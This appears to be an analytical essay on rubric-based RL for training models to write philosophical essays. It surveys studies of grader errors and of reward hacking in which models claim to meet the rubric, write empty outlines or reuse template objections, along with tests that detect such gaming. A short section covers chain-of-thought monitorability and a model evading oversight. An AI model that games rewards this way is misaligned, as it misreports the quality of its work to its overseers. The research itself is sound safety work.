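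There is some reason to expect these errors outside medicine. The mix of errors was nearly the same in both subjects and throughout training, and it was much the same for the weak grader as for the strong one, though the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. Checking a text against any list of requirements may go wrong in these ways. But most of the medical and scientific criteria were about whether an answer contained something, and judging how far an objection succeeds could go wrong differently. For instance, Opus 4 made its mistake about Aunt Dahlia by following the critique's faulty reasoning.

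Almost a third of all the false credits went to answers that did only one of two required things. This is a problem for the protocol-level rubrics described earlier, which put several demands into one paragraph. A trainer could instead have the grader judge each demand separately, quoting the essay for each, and have a program multiply the verdicts. The grader would then have less chance to overlook a missing reply.

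### A higher score for a worse answer

Even a grader that applied every criterion correctly wouldn't solve the problem if the criteria described a good answer poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by showing the panel pairs of answers to the same medical question, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

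They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered everything else: factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. In science, where training did the least damage, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

The team attributes this to rubrics mostly rewarding inclusion. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that presence criteria, which reward including something, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the grader to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more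 false ones. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead or go off topic.

This evidence is correlational. The team didn't retrain a model on a rubric with more weight on faults, and it ran each condition only once. The judges without a rubric may also have just disliked long answers, though their taste doesn't easily explain the rise in false claims, and all three judges leaned the same way.

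An argument rubric that only checks whether elements such as a thesis or an objection are present would have the same imbalance, which is another reason to use quality criteria and penalties.

### Essays that announce their own virtues

A model can score even higher by saying in its answer that it meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL*, by Wang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, compares two ways of preparing small models for rubric training. In one, a larger model was given the rubric and wrote full answers, which the small model learned to imitate. In the other, the small model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, also given the rubric, showed it which next words were more likely at each point. The small models from both methods then went through reinforcement learning on rubric scores.

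After 600 steps of that training on science questions, 75.2% of the first model's answers mentioned the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length, compared with 1.7% of the second model's. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first model's answer included statements that a full derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave it 1.000. The second model's answer gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

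The team had the same grader score the suspicious answers again, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means more than half of its score had depended on the grader accepting such claims. The second model's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

The larger model had been told not to mention the rubric. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of its answers made claims about it anyway, that the small model copied them, and that the grader then rewarded them. When the team stopped telling the larger model to maximise the score, the small model used a different trick, writing outlines of answers without the content.

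Essays leave even more room for this because good philosophical prose includes signposts. Pryor's skeleton for students has the writer announce the strongest objection and then say that it fails. A model could learn to write "I now turn to the strongest objection, stated as its defenders would state it" and follow it with something weak. Banning signposts would hurt honest essays too. The team's final evaluation used a better rule: the grader had to quote the passage that supplied the required content, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. On an essay, the grader would quote the sentences that give the objection's reasons. If it can find only the announcement, the essay gets no credit.

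### Changing which criteria count

A model can perfect a trick only if training keeps rewarding it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. The researchers, several of them also at Scale AI, tested the method in August 2026 on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, was the held-out judge. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions.

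Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers improved according to both the training grader and the held-out judge until about step 240. The held-out judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training grader's kept rising to 72%. In science, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists that would suit any question, and all of them ran to the maximum length.

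Leaving out about half the criteria slowed the decline. Late in training, the held-out judge gave the science answers 57.4% on average, compared with 50.4% with all the criteria included, and the medical answers 30.1%, compared with 28.2%. Most of the gain came on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations. Leaving out 60% was worse than leaving out nothing, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

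The authors offer a tentative explanation for why this hurts templates more than good answers. Let f be the share of criteria left out, wₖ the weight of criterion k, and δₖ how far the answer is above its group's average on that criterion. Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, which makes no difference after the division by the standard deviation. But it adds noise to the lead, with variance

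f(1 − f) × (sum of wₖ²δₖ²)

Suppose every weight is 1 and two essays are each ahead of their group by 0.8 in total. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second is ahead by 0.2 on each of four. If f is one half, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.4 for the first essay and 0.2 for the second. The model therefore gets a less reliable signal from an essay that uses a trick to gain on one criterion than from one that is somewhat better on several.

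Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, and that peak was about as high as the one without dropout. A trainer who can run a held-out judge every 20 steps could get much the same result by stopping at the peak.

Essays would need a different way of choosing which criteria to drop. If a trainer drops "answers the objection" but keeps "raises a serious objection", she rewards unanswered objections for that step. One variant of the method drops similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick, and it did better than dropping criteria one at a time. For an argument, the criteria to drop together would be the ones that depend on each other. The list also has to be fairly long, because the method always keeps at least three criteria, so the four-part rubric for the essays on meat would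 lose only one.

### Training on writing and debate

None of these studies trained a model on philosophical essays. The nearest work concerns writing in general. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies rubric training to open-ended writing, with a separate rubric for each request. The grader gives each item a whole-number score, on a scale with a description for every interval, and adds comments. This suits quality criteria better than yes-or-no questions do. It is also close to a short scale with described scores, which Cooper and colleagues' difficulties with fine scores give a reason to use. But the instructions require the grader to name strengths as well as possible improvements, which may lead it to credit essays with strengths they don't have.

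Debate is another way to strengthen a weak grader. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each can gain by pointing out the other's faults. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) report the conclusions stated in their titles. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the feedback. An opponent could keep the grader from crediting "killing is still killing" as a reply by pointing out that it assumes the conclusion. But debate can discourage charity, because a debater is rewarded for winning. Nussbaum and Kardash's students left out counterarguments when told to persuade, and rewarding a model for persuading a judge could similarly encourage it to give the other side its weakest reading. To avoid this, a trainer could use the opponent only to find faults and base the reward on the rubric.

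### Anthropic's trained traits

Anthropic trains its Claude models for something close to charity in political discussion. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024. The traits are written in the first person, and one is about trying to "understand and explain different perspectives with nuance". Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, which is nearly Rapoport's first rule.

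Traits are general descriptions, like the generic rubric that did poorly for Gunjal and colleagues, so this training may improve a model's manner more than its arguments on a particular question. Some traits also discourage a clear thesis. Claude is meant to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, because Anthropic thinks people should be able to form their own political judgements. That is a sensible aim for a product with users of every party, but a philosophy essay has to defend a position, so a trainer who wants essays would need to stop this reticence from spreading to them.

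Anthropic tested the result with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides. A Claude model graded the answers on two measures relevant to charity. Even-handedness measures whether both requests got answers of similar depth, engagement and evidence. "Opposing perspectives" measures whether an answer acknowledges the other side, which the grader judges partly by looking for "however" and "although" statements.

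| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, yet Llama 4 was far less even-handed, so a model can mention counterarguments as often as its rivals and still treat the two sides very differently. Some of the requests also asked for a persuasive essay, where the user may not have wanted a counterargument. Anthropic presents the measure as a test and doesn't mention using it as a reward. As a reward, it would be largely a presence criterion, and a model can very easily add a word like "although."

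Comparing pairs of answers is more promising. A trainer could ask for the best case for a thesis and the best case against it, and reward the model when both are good. The model couldn't earn that reward with a single phrase, although it might with two equally empty essays. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while the Claude grader marked such pairs down. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, so a high rate of agreement can hide a difference over the evasive answers that a model might learn to give in training.

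The scores aren't enough to tell how much of the fairness came from character training, because the tested Claude models also had instructions like those in every Claude.ai conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic explains in a later post on elections that the Claude.ai instructions reinforce the training.

### Rewarding the essay or the private reasoning

A trainer could have the grader score both the essay and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The essay alone may not show whether the writer weighed an objection before settling on a thesis, which is the better habit, or settled first and looked for an objection afterwards.

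A model can also follow a template in its private reasoning. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) describes training models to debate with themselves in several "voices" before answering. Part of the reward was for returning to an earlier voice at least once, for instance from A to B and back to A, which the paper treats as a sign of deeper reconsideration. A model can earn this part by labelling a paragraph "Voice A" without reconsidering anything. The reward also included a check against the correct answer, which limited the gain from empty switching, but a philosophical essay has no such check.

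Another reason for developers not to grade a model's reasoning is that they want to read it for signs of misbehaviour. If graders punish suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It has disclosed that graders accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability, and it still aims not to grade chains of thought. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer for the safety research group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's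 analysis.

This concern became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TNW (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. TNW didn't link this to graders having seen the reasoning, so the report isn't evidence about that risk.

For argumentative virtues, it is better to reward only the essay and read the reasoning without grading it, because the reasoning can reveal things that the essay hides. If the model reasons that the rubric probably rewards raising an objection and that the one about tradition will be easy to answer, the trainer knows that the essay's concession is a formality. If the grader rewards the reasoning too, she can expect a show of open-mindedness there as well. Even ungraded reasoning is affected by training, however, because rewarding the essay also strengthens whatever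 reasoning came before a high-scoring one, including reasoning about how to please the grader.

### Teaching by exercise

Philosophy students learn to argue partly by taking other people's arguments apart, and Ryu and colleagues tested whether models can too. Using reconstructions that their system had produced, they trained a model by imitation, with no reward, to write out an argument's premises and conclusion. They then trained it on each of seven other tasks and compared it with models that had skipped the reconstruction training. The tasks included choosing the more convincing of two arguments, finding an unstated premise and answering questions about legal reasoning.

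Qwen3 models of two sizes trained on reconstruction came first on six of the seven tasks and second on the other, so the skill carried over. The larger model's score rose from 54.7 to 62.9 on the legal task, but only from 92.5 to 92.9 on choosing the more convincing argument. The team also trained models on free-form analyses of arguments, and the larger one did worse on six of the seven tasks than with no exercise at all. Models seem to learn something from spelling out premises that they don't learn from general commentary on arguments.

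The results were more mixed when the team gave the exercise, without further training, to models that had already learned to follow instructions. One model improved on five tasks and got worse on the legal and logical ones. The other improved on six, including rating the quality of arguments, where its score rose from 22.4 to 33.8.

Learning to reconstruct fallacious arguments hurt performance on the other tasks, so the team left those arguments out of the main training. The team thinks performance fell because the test arguments contained few fallacies. But a model that practises only on sound arguments may learn to repair bad ones instead of reconstructing them faithfully. A trainer who wants faithful reconstruction would have to put the fallacies back and accept somewhat worse performance on the other tasks.

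In all seven tasks, the model judges or analyses an argument that somebody else has written. It never has to write an essay, so the experiment doesn't show that a model which has learned to reconstruct Kant will treat him fairly when it argues against him. The experiment is better evidence for using the exercise to train graders.

Exercises of this kind might still be useful before rubric training. The model in *OPD Before RL* probably picked up its false claims from answers written to score well on a rubric, whereas a reconstruction is written to match a passage. A trainer could even reward reconstructions directly with the logic program and judge from Ryu and colleagues' system. She couldn't rely on the logic program alone, because a model would soon learn to always add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which, as the team notes, makes almost any argument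 valid.

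## Testing whether a gain is real virtue or a template

If a model's essays score higher on objection anticipation after rubric training, the model may have got better at finding serious objections, or it may have learned a stock paragraph that the grader scores highly. The score alone can't distinguish these, so a trainer needs test cases in which a model with the virtue would respond differently from one using a template.

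### Habit, motive and judgement

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that doing what a just person would do isn't enough to make someone just. He must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. Aristotle compares this with grammar, where someone can write a correct sentence by luck, or because another person told him what to write, without being a grammarian.

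In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired excellence that combines a characteristic motivation with reliable success in achieving its aim. On this view, a fair-minded person wants to treat opposing views fairly and usually does. Jason Baehr gives motive even more weight in *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), since he thinks traits like open-mindedness are virtues because they involve caring about truth and understanding. He later added judgement, the ability to tell when a situation calls for the trait and how much of it, so an open-minded person doesn't reconsider basic arithmetic whenever someone questions it.

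Philosophers of argument disagree about whether an arguer's virtues bear on the quality of the argument. Daniel Cohen and Andrew Aberdein want to explain good arguing through the traits of good arguers, such as a willingness to listen to others and to change one's own position. Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury objected in 2013 that an argument is good when its premises give good reason to accept its conclusion, whoever makes it, even a liar. Aberdein answered that criticising the arguer is sometimes a legitimate way to appraise the argument, for instance when we have to take the arguer's word for something.

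Bowell and Kingsbury's view suits a grader marking one essay, because whether the reply to the objection about painless killing works doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a trainer also wants to know how the model will write thousands of essays that nobody will mark. That is a question about the writer, so Cohen and Aberdein's approach is more useful to her.

A trainer can test a gain without settling whether the model has a motive. Nobody knows how to find out whether a language model wants to be fair, or whether "wants" is the right word. In people, motive matters partly because it predicts what they will do when nobody is checking. A student who includes objections only to please her teacher will stop when she writes for someone who doesn't ask for them. A trainer can check for similar behavior in a model by watching how it writes when the template no longer earns a reward, or when the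 virtue calls for something else. A model that passed every such test might still lack what Baehr values in a person, but its readers would be no worse off.

Carlsmith points out that we become less sure how a concept applies as we extend it to less familiar cases, and that even the standards of consistency may be open to dispute. He adds that good philosophy sometimes revises a practice, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides it is wrong. A trainer should therefore rely mostly on test cases where competent philosophers agree about what a fair writer would do.

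Aristotle held that people acquire the habit of justice by acting justly, as they become builders by building. This gives some support to rewarding a model for raising objections before it has any skill at choosing them, even if the reward reaches only its conduct and not its motive. But Aristotle also notes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. A model rewarded for writing "some may argue" will, through practice, make a habit of the phrase.

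### Moving the objection into another essay

The trainer can test whether objections are specific to their essays by moving each essay's objection and reply into an essay on an unrelated thesis, in place of that essay's own, and having the same grader score them there. An objection about painless killing, moved from an essay on killing animals to one on voting systems, should lose almost all of its score because it attacks nothing that the new essay claims. A paragraph such as "Some may feel that this view overlooks the complexity of real cases, but the main argument still stands" will fit the new essay as well as the old one, so its score should barely change.

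The following scores are invented. Before training, a model's objections average 0.40 when scored in the essays they were written for. Two different training runs both raise this average to 0.62.

| Model | Objection score in its own essay | Score after the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| After run A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| After run B | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

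In run A the model learned a template, since its paragraphs keep nearly nine tenths of their score on a subject they weren't written for. The part of the score that depends on the thesis fell from 0.32 to 0.07, so the model argues less about the question than it did before training. Run B's paragraphs lose most of their score on a different subject, and the part that depends on the thesis has grown. Both runs score 0.62, so a trainer who saw only that score would have no reason to prefer either.

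If the drop has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 50 essays, the average drop has a standard error of about 0.035. Run A's drop could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.14, which is still far from run B's. An intermediate average, such as 0.35 after the move, is harder to interpret because it could mean that every paragraph is half generic or that half the essays use a template. The individual scores will usually show which.

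A high score after the move may also come from a flaw in the grader. A grader that scores the paragraph without reading the rest of the essay will give full marks to an irrelevant objection, even one specific to another thesis. To check for this, the trainer can also move some objections that philosophers wrote against particular theses. If those keep their scores, she has learned nothing about the model and needs a better grader.

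The new thesis has to be far enough from the old one, because a good objection can also apply to a related thesis. The objection about painless killing, for example, should keep some force in an essay against animal experiments. Even with a distant thesis, the test will miss a weak objection that is specific to its subject. "People have always eaten meat" would score badly in an essay on voting, but it is still the objection a writer picks in an essay against eating meat when she wants an easy win.

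### Deleting what earned the credit

A second kind of edit checks whether a criterion's credit depends on the text that is supposed to earn it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, ran this check on graders of medical answers. They call a high score on a criterion "vacuous credit" when the answer lacks what the criterion requires. In one of their cases, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

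The deletion test used 1,000 answers from training, and GPT-5.5 edited each one in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion required and kept the general remarks. The other, a control, removed general remarks and kept the required content. The graders scored the original and both edits. The table gives the share of credits that remained after each edit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
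|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control matters because graders sometimes withdraw credit when a text changes in any way, and here they withdrew 5% to 7% of credits. When the required content was deleted, GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit only about 11 percentage points more often than in the control, and GPT-5.4-mini about 25 points more often. If GPT-5.5 left some of the required content in, these figures make the graders look worse than they are. Some answers may also have lacked the content from the start, but then the original credit was already undeserved.

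Even rare vacuous credit can affect what a model learns. Fan and Yoon found that removing a single mistaken award could turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, so that training would discourage the answer. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these graders, its reward rose but its score from three stronger judges, which all had to agree on each criterion, fell.

The same test is easy to run on essays. In the essay on meat, the trainer deletes the sentence saying that killing deprives the animal of a life it would have enjoyed, and leaves "this objection, though serious, does not succeed". In a control copy, she deletes a sentence about how many people eat meat. If the reply's score hardly changes in either copy, the grader has been rewarding the announcement that the objection fails. The one-word test for distinctions also works as an edit. She replaces "making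 suffer" and "killing" with "harming" throughout the essay and checks whether the grader removes the credit it gave for the distinction. Someone other than the grader should make the edits, because a grader that overlooks a missing reply may also overlook what it was supposed to delete.

These deletions first test the grader. If the grader passes, they can also test the writer, because any sentence that can be deleted without loss contributed nothing.

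Fan and Yoon's remedy is to ask the grader for three scores on every criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. To use invented numbers, "Killing is still killing" might get 0.7 for satisfying the criterion on replies, 0.6 for containing a reply, and only 0.1 for support, so its final score would be 0.1. When they removed the evidence checks from their method, scores on two medical benchmarks fell by a modest 1.22 and 2.59 points, though each figure comes from a single training run.

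They also used a check that doesn't depend on how the grader interprets a criterion. A small model answered multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's response, and the team kept only questions that the small model couldn't answer without it. For an essay, a question might be why the writer thinks a painless death still wrongs the animal. If the small model can answer this only after reading the essay, the essay contains a reply.

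### Questions that don't call for an objection

One way to test for the judgement component in Baehr's account is to ask the model for answers that need no counterargument, such as an explanation of why a short proof is valid, a report of Kant's argument as he gave it, or the opening speech for one side of a debate in which somebody else speaks for the other. If the model added objections to 5 of 100 such answers before training and adds them to 60 afterwards, the reward has taught it to include objections without teaching it to recognise when they are needed. If the rate stays low while its objections on disputed questions improve, that is better evidence of judgement.

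The wording of a request can make this test too easy. A model can learn that "summarise" means no objections and "defend" means one, which is only a slightly longer template. A harder version could borrow from Fan and Yoon's training method, which pairs each medical question with a copy in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age, so that a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other. A trainer could ask for one essay on whether it is wrong to kill animals for food, and another on whether it is wrong to raise them for food in conditions that make them suffer. The objection about painless killing is central to the first essay and almost irrelevant to the second. A model that raises it in both has learned to attach that objection to the subject of meat. Moving the objection paragraph to an essay on voting would not reveal this.

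Paired questions can also test the use of distinctions. One version of the abortion argument uses "person" without explaining it, and another defines the word at the start and keeps to that definition. A writer who understands why the distinction between senses of "person" matters will draw it for the first version, but will either omit it or attack the definition for the second. Graders have trouble with distinctions, so comparing a model's responses to the two versions may be more reliable than scoring either essay.

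### Would the other side accept the summary?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which someone answers questions as if he held a view he rejects, and people who hold it try to tell his answers from those of other believers. To test a model's charity, a trainer could ask some Kantians to write short defences of Kant's view of lying, mix in the model's versions, and have other Kantians guess which ones believers wrote. If the judges do no better than chance, the model can state the view as its holders would.

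Style can spoil the result, because readers may recognize the model's prose rather than judge its philosophy, so somebody should first rewrite all the defences in one plain style. Believers may also prefer a flattering account of their view to an accurate one. The same Kantians should therefore list the points where Kant's own text is weak, so that the trainer can check whether the model's summary fixed them without saying so. Even a perfect pass shows only that the model can state the view, not that it gives the view any weight. Catapano's experiments on taking an opponent's perspective suggested that these are separate questions.

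Reconstruction scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave a model an argument's premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave it the conclusion and asked for the premises. For instance, a model might read that it isn't irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasant experiences, and would have to conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

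A language model compared each answer with a reference list. The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference statements that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks poor. The team read one model's reasoning and found mechanical causes. Models often listed three to six possible conclusions where the reference had one. A model that lists four, including the right one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4 despite finding the conclusion. Some models also split a reference statement such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two and got no credit because neither half matched the whole.

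The team then varied the instructions for five newer models. Stating the number of premises in the argument raised four models' scores by 0.14 to 0.18 on those questions. A short explanation of what counts as an argument added 0.07 to 0.11 for three models in one version of the task, but a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't improve. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini's score to 0.20. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but the team picked those instructions after seeing the results, which inflates every model's score. Using one fixed set of instructions for all five raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

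Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the low scoring came from format and framing. This may go slightly too far, because the number of premises is also a real hint about where an author's argument stops. Still, if a model's average on a test like this rose from 0.51 to 0.58 after rubric training, the model might have learned only how long a list scores best. A trainer can guard against this by fixing at least two sets of instructions in advance and testing the model with each set before and after training. A real gain should appear under every set.

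They also found that removing the source passage barely hurt models' ability to find the conclusion, and often improved it. Gemini gained between 0.13 and 0.27. The team thinks models have already learned these standard arguments. A test of charity that uses Kant may therefore measure memory, and so may a small reader model's questions about an essay on Kant. An argument from an unpublished paper or a student's essay would be a better test, because the model has to work it out from the text.

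The study is preliminary. One annotator reviewed the reference arguments, all of which came from one model, and the judge agreed only moderately with human marks (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No person took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

### Objections that the writer didn't choose

An essay can pass all of these tests and still avoid the objection that matters most. To check for this, a trainer can have two or three philosophers list the most serious objections to a thesis, in order, before they see any essay on it, and then count how often the model's essays deal with one near the top of their lists. The philosophers have to work separately, because the overlap between their lists shows how much agreement a trainer can expect from the model. If an essay raises an objection that none of them listed, someone needs to judge it on its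 merits, since it may be better than theirs.

A trainer can compare a model's essay with its answer in a fresh conversation, where it has no essay to defend. Suppose the essay argues that killing animals for food is wrong and answers only the objection from tradition. The trainer then asks for the best objection to the essay's claim. If the model names painless killing, it can find the better objection but left it out of the essay. More training in finding objections wouldn't fix this, and the omission is about as close as an outside observer can get to evidence about motive. If the model names tradition again, it lacks the skill, and the exercises with critical questions that helped students might be worth trying.

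It also helps to have a held-out judge compare the outputs overall without the rubric, since Mahmoud's panel mostly preferred the opposite answers when it had one. For essays, a philosopher could read one essay from before training and one from after, in random order, and say which better defends its thesis. If she prefers the later essays and the rubric score has also risen, the criteria are probably tracking something she cares about. If only the rubric score has risen, the trainer should find out why before training further. The paired essays should be of similar length, since the philosopher may simply dislike long ones.

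### Whether an objection changes the claim

Willingness to modify one's position is hard to judge from a finished essay, because the writer chose both the thesis and the objection. So the trainer can supply an objection after the model has written its essay. She sends a strong one that the model didn't consider and asks it to revise. In another copy of the conversation, she sends a weak objection of the same length, in the same confident tone. For the essay on meat, the strong objection might be that the writer's premise about an animal's future would also condemn letting a wild deer starve when one could feed it, and the weak one might be that lions eat meat.

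| Model's response | Strong objection | Weak objection |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Narrows the thesis, adds a premise or concedes | Explains the mistake and keeps the thesis |
| Stock reply | Praises the point and keeps the thesis | Praises the point and keeps the thesis |
| Deferential | Gives way | Gives way |

The weak objection is necessary because a model that always gives way would otherwise look open-minded. Some models may do this, since developers train many of them to please users. The trainer should also check that somebody could still deny the revised thesis. Philosophers may disagree about how strong the objection about deer is, and a model that keeps its thesis and explains why we owe less to wild animals than to the ones we kill has responded well. Repeating the original argument would count against it.

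### Rewarding a criterion or keeping it as a test

A model could learn to pass any of these tests without writing better objections if a trainer added the test to the reward, as she will be tempted to do after seeing run A. If she rewarded the difference between an objection's score in its own essay and its score when moved to another essay, the model could raise that difference by filling the same empty paragraph with words about animals and farms, which would look out of place in an essay on voting. The objection would be no better, and she could no longer use a high difference as evidence that it was.

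Fan and Yoon found a partial way around this. At the end of each stage of training, they gave more weight to the requirements the model kept failing and reworded unclear criteria. A new wording had to agree better with a reference panel on answers kept out of training, and couldn't change what the criterion required. A model trained from the start on the final rubric, with no further changes, recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain on one benchmark and 20.7% on another. They infer that the sequence of changes was valuable, though they ran each version only once. This gives someone training a model on essays a reason to let test results guide changes to the reward. But once she has rewritten a criterion because of a test, that test has influenced training, and she needs another to judge the result. Stopping training whenever a test score peaks also makes that test less reliable for judging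 the result, though more slowly.

Some criteria remain nearly as useful when they become rewards. For example, if a grader must quote the premise that an objection attacks, the model has to attack a premise to score well. The tests worth holding out of training are those a model can pass without the virtue they measure, and those too expensive to run on every essay, such as comparing the model's objections with philosophers' own lists.

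The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks that judgements of how good an answer seems should be kept entirely for testing. Dai is a long-standing contributor to work on AI safety and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He argued this in a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong. He had imagined himself in a few years trying to evaluate complex philosophical constructs from a superintelligent AI that might or might not be competent, and another user had joked that at least we can train AIs to sound plausible.

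Dai answered that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find different, incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy, depending on the path they take. If a developer trains an AI directly to be plausible, he wrote, "there's little assurance that we actually end up with philosophical truth". Such training also makes it harder to tell whether the AI is competent, since it will sound competent either way. He would prefer to train the AI by some other method, have an independent reason to expect competence, and use plausibility only to detect errors. He said he wasn't totally sure of this, because he is confused about the nature of philosophical reasoning himself.

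A critic in the same thread asked how else anyone would train the AI. Imitating human philosophers is a reasonable baseline but probably wouldn't be good enough without further optimisation. Rewarding consistency, or training on questions where humans are confident and hoping the skill carries over, still relies on some notion of what seems right. Training an AI in an environment where good philosophy is useful for something else might make it capable, but wouldn't ensure that it gave its best answers when asked, and the critic had no idea what such an environment would look like. The critic thought that everyone, including a person thinking alone, optimises for something like "how good do you think it is". A person thinking alone does have the advantage of being no cleverer when producing ideas than when judging them.

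Dai found the idea of a useful environment interesting, but still thought some of the alternatives better than optimising for plausibility directly. The critic's last point is the strongest for a trainer, because it places the danger in the gap between the writer's skill and the judge's. Quality criteria also rely on judgements of plausibility, since a grader who scores how far an objection succeeds is judging how convincing it is. But an objection is much smaller than a philosophy, and Cooper and colleagues gave reasons to think that people judge such things more reliably. Rewarding these criteria therefore carries less of the risk Dai describes, though the risk grows if the model becomes much better at writing objections than the grader is at spotting their flaws.

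Others would accept that risk to get better philosophy sooner. Bentham's Bulldog recommends training AIs not to give sloppy answers, designing tests of philosophical ability, and having philosophers evaluate AIs until some are better at philosophy than current people. Shulman's plan is to trust the AIs that do best in subjects where answers can be checked. In a discussion of that plan on Forethought's newsletter, one participant suggests asking whether the norms the AIs follow seem independently plausible, as well as whether their past answers were right. An argument rubric makes that easier because it states some of the norms explicitly, so philosophers can dispute them before training begins.

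Mistaking a template for a virtue can lead to misplaced trust as well as bad essays. A commenter on the forum post *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* worries that progress on the easier parts of AI philosophy will give people a false sense of security, since at present AIs do philosophy so badly that almost nobody trusts them with it. People will trust a model more if it states a thesis, answers an objection and sounds fair, whether or not it deserves that trust.

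This gives developers a reason to have people outside the training make some of the judgements. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running the *AI philosophy competition*, which uses outside judges, including the philosophers Cian Dorr and Jake Nebel, and offers $11,000 in prizes. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. One reader of the announcement asked whether the winning methods will be general ways of making AIs better at philosophy or patches for faults in current models that companies would probably fix anyway.
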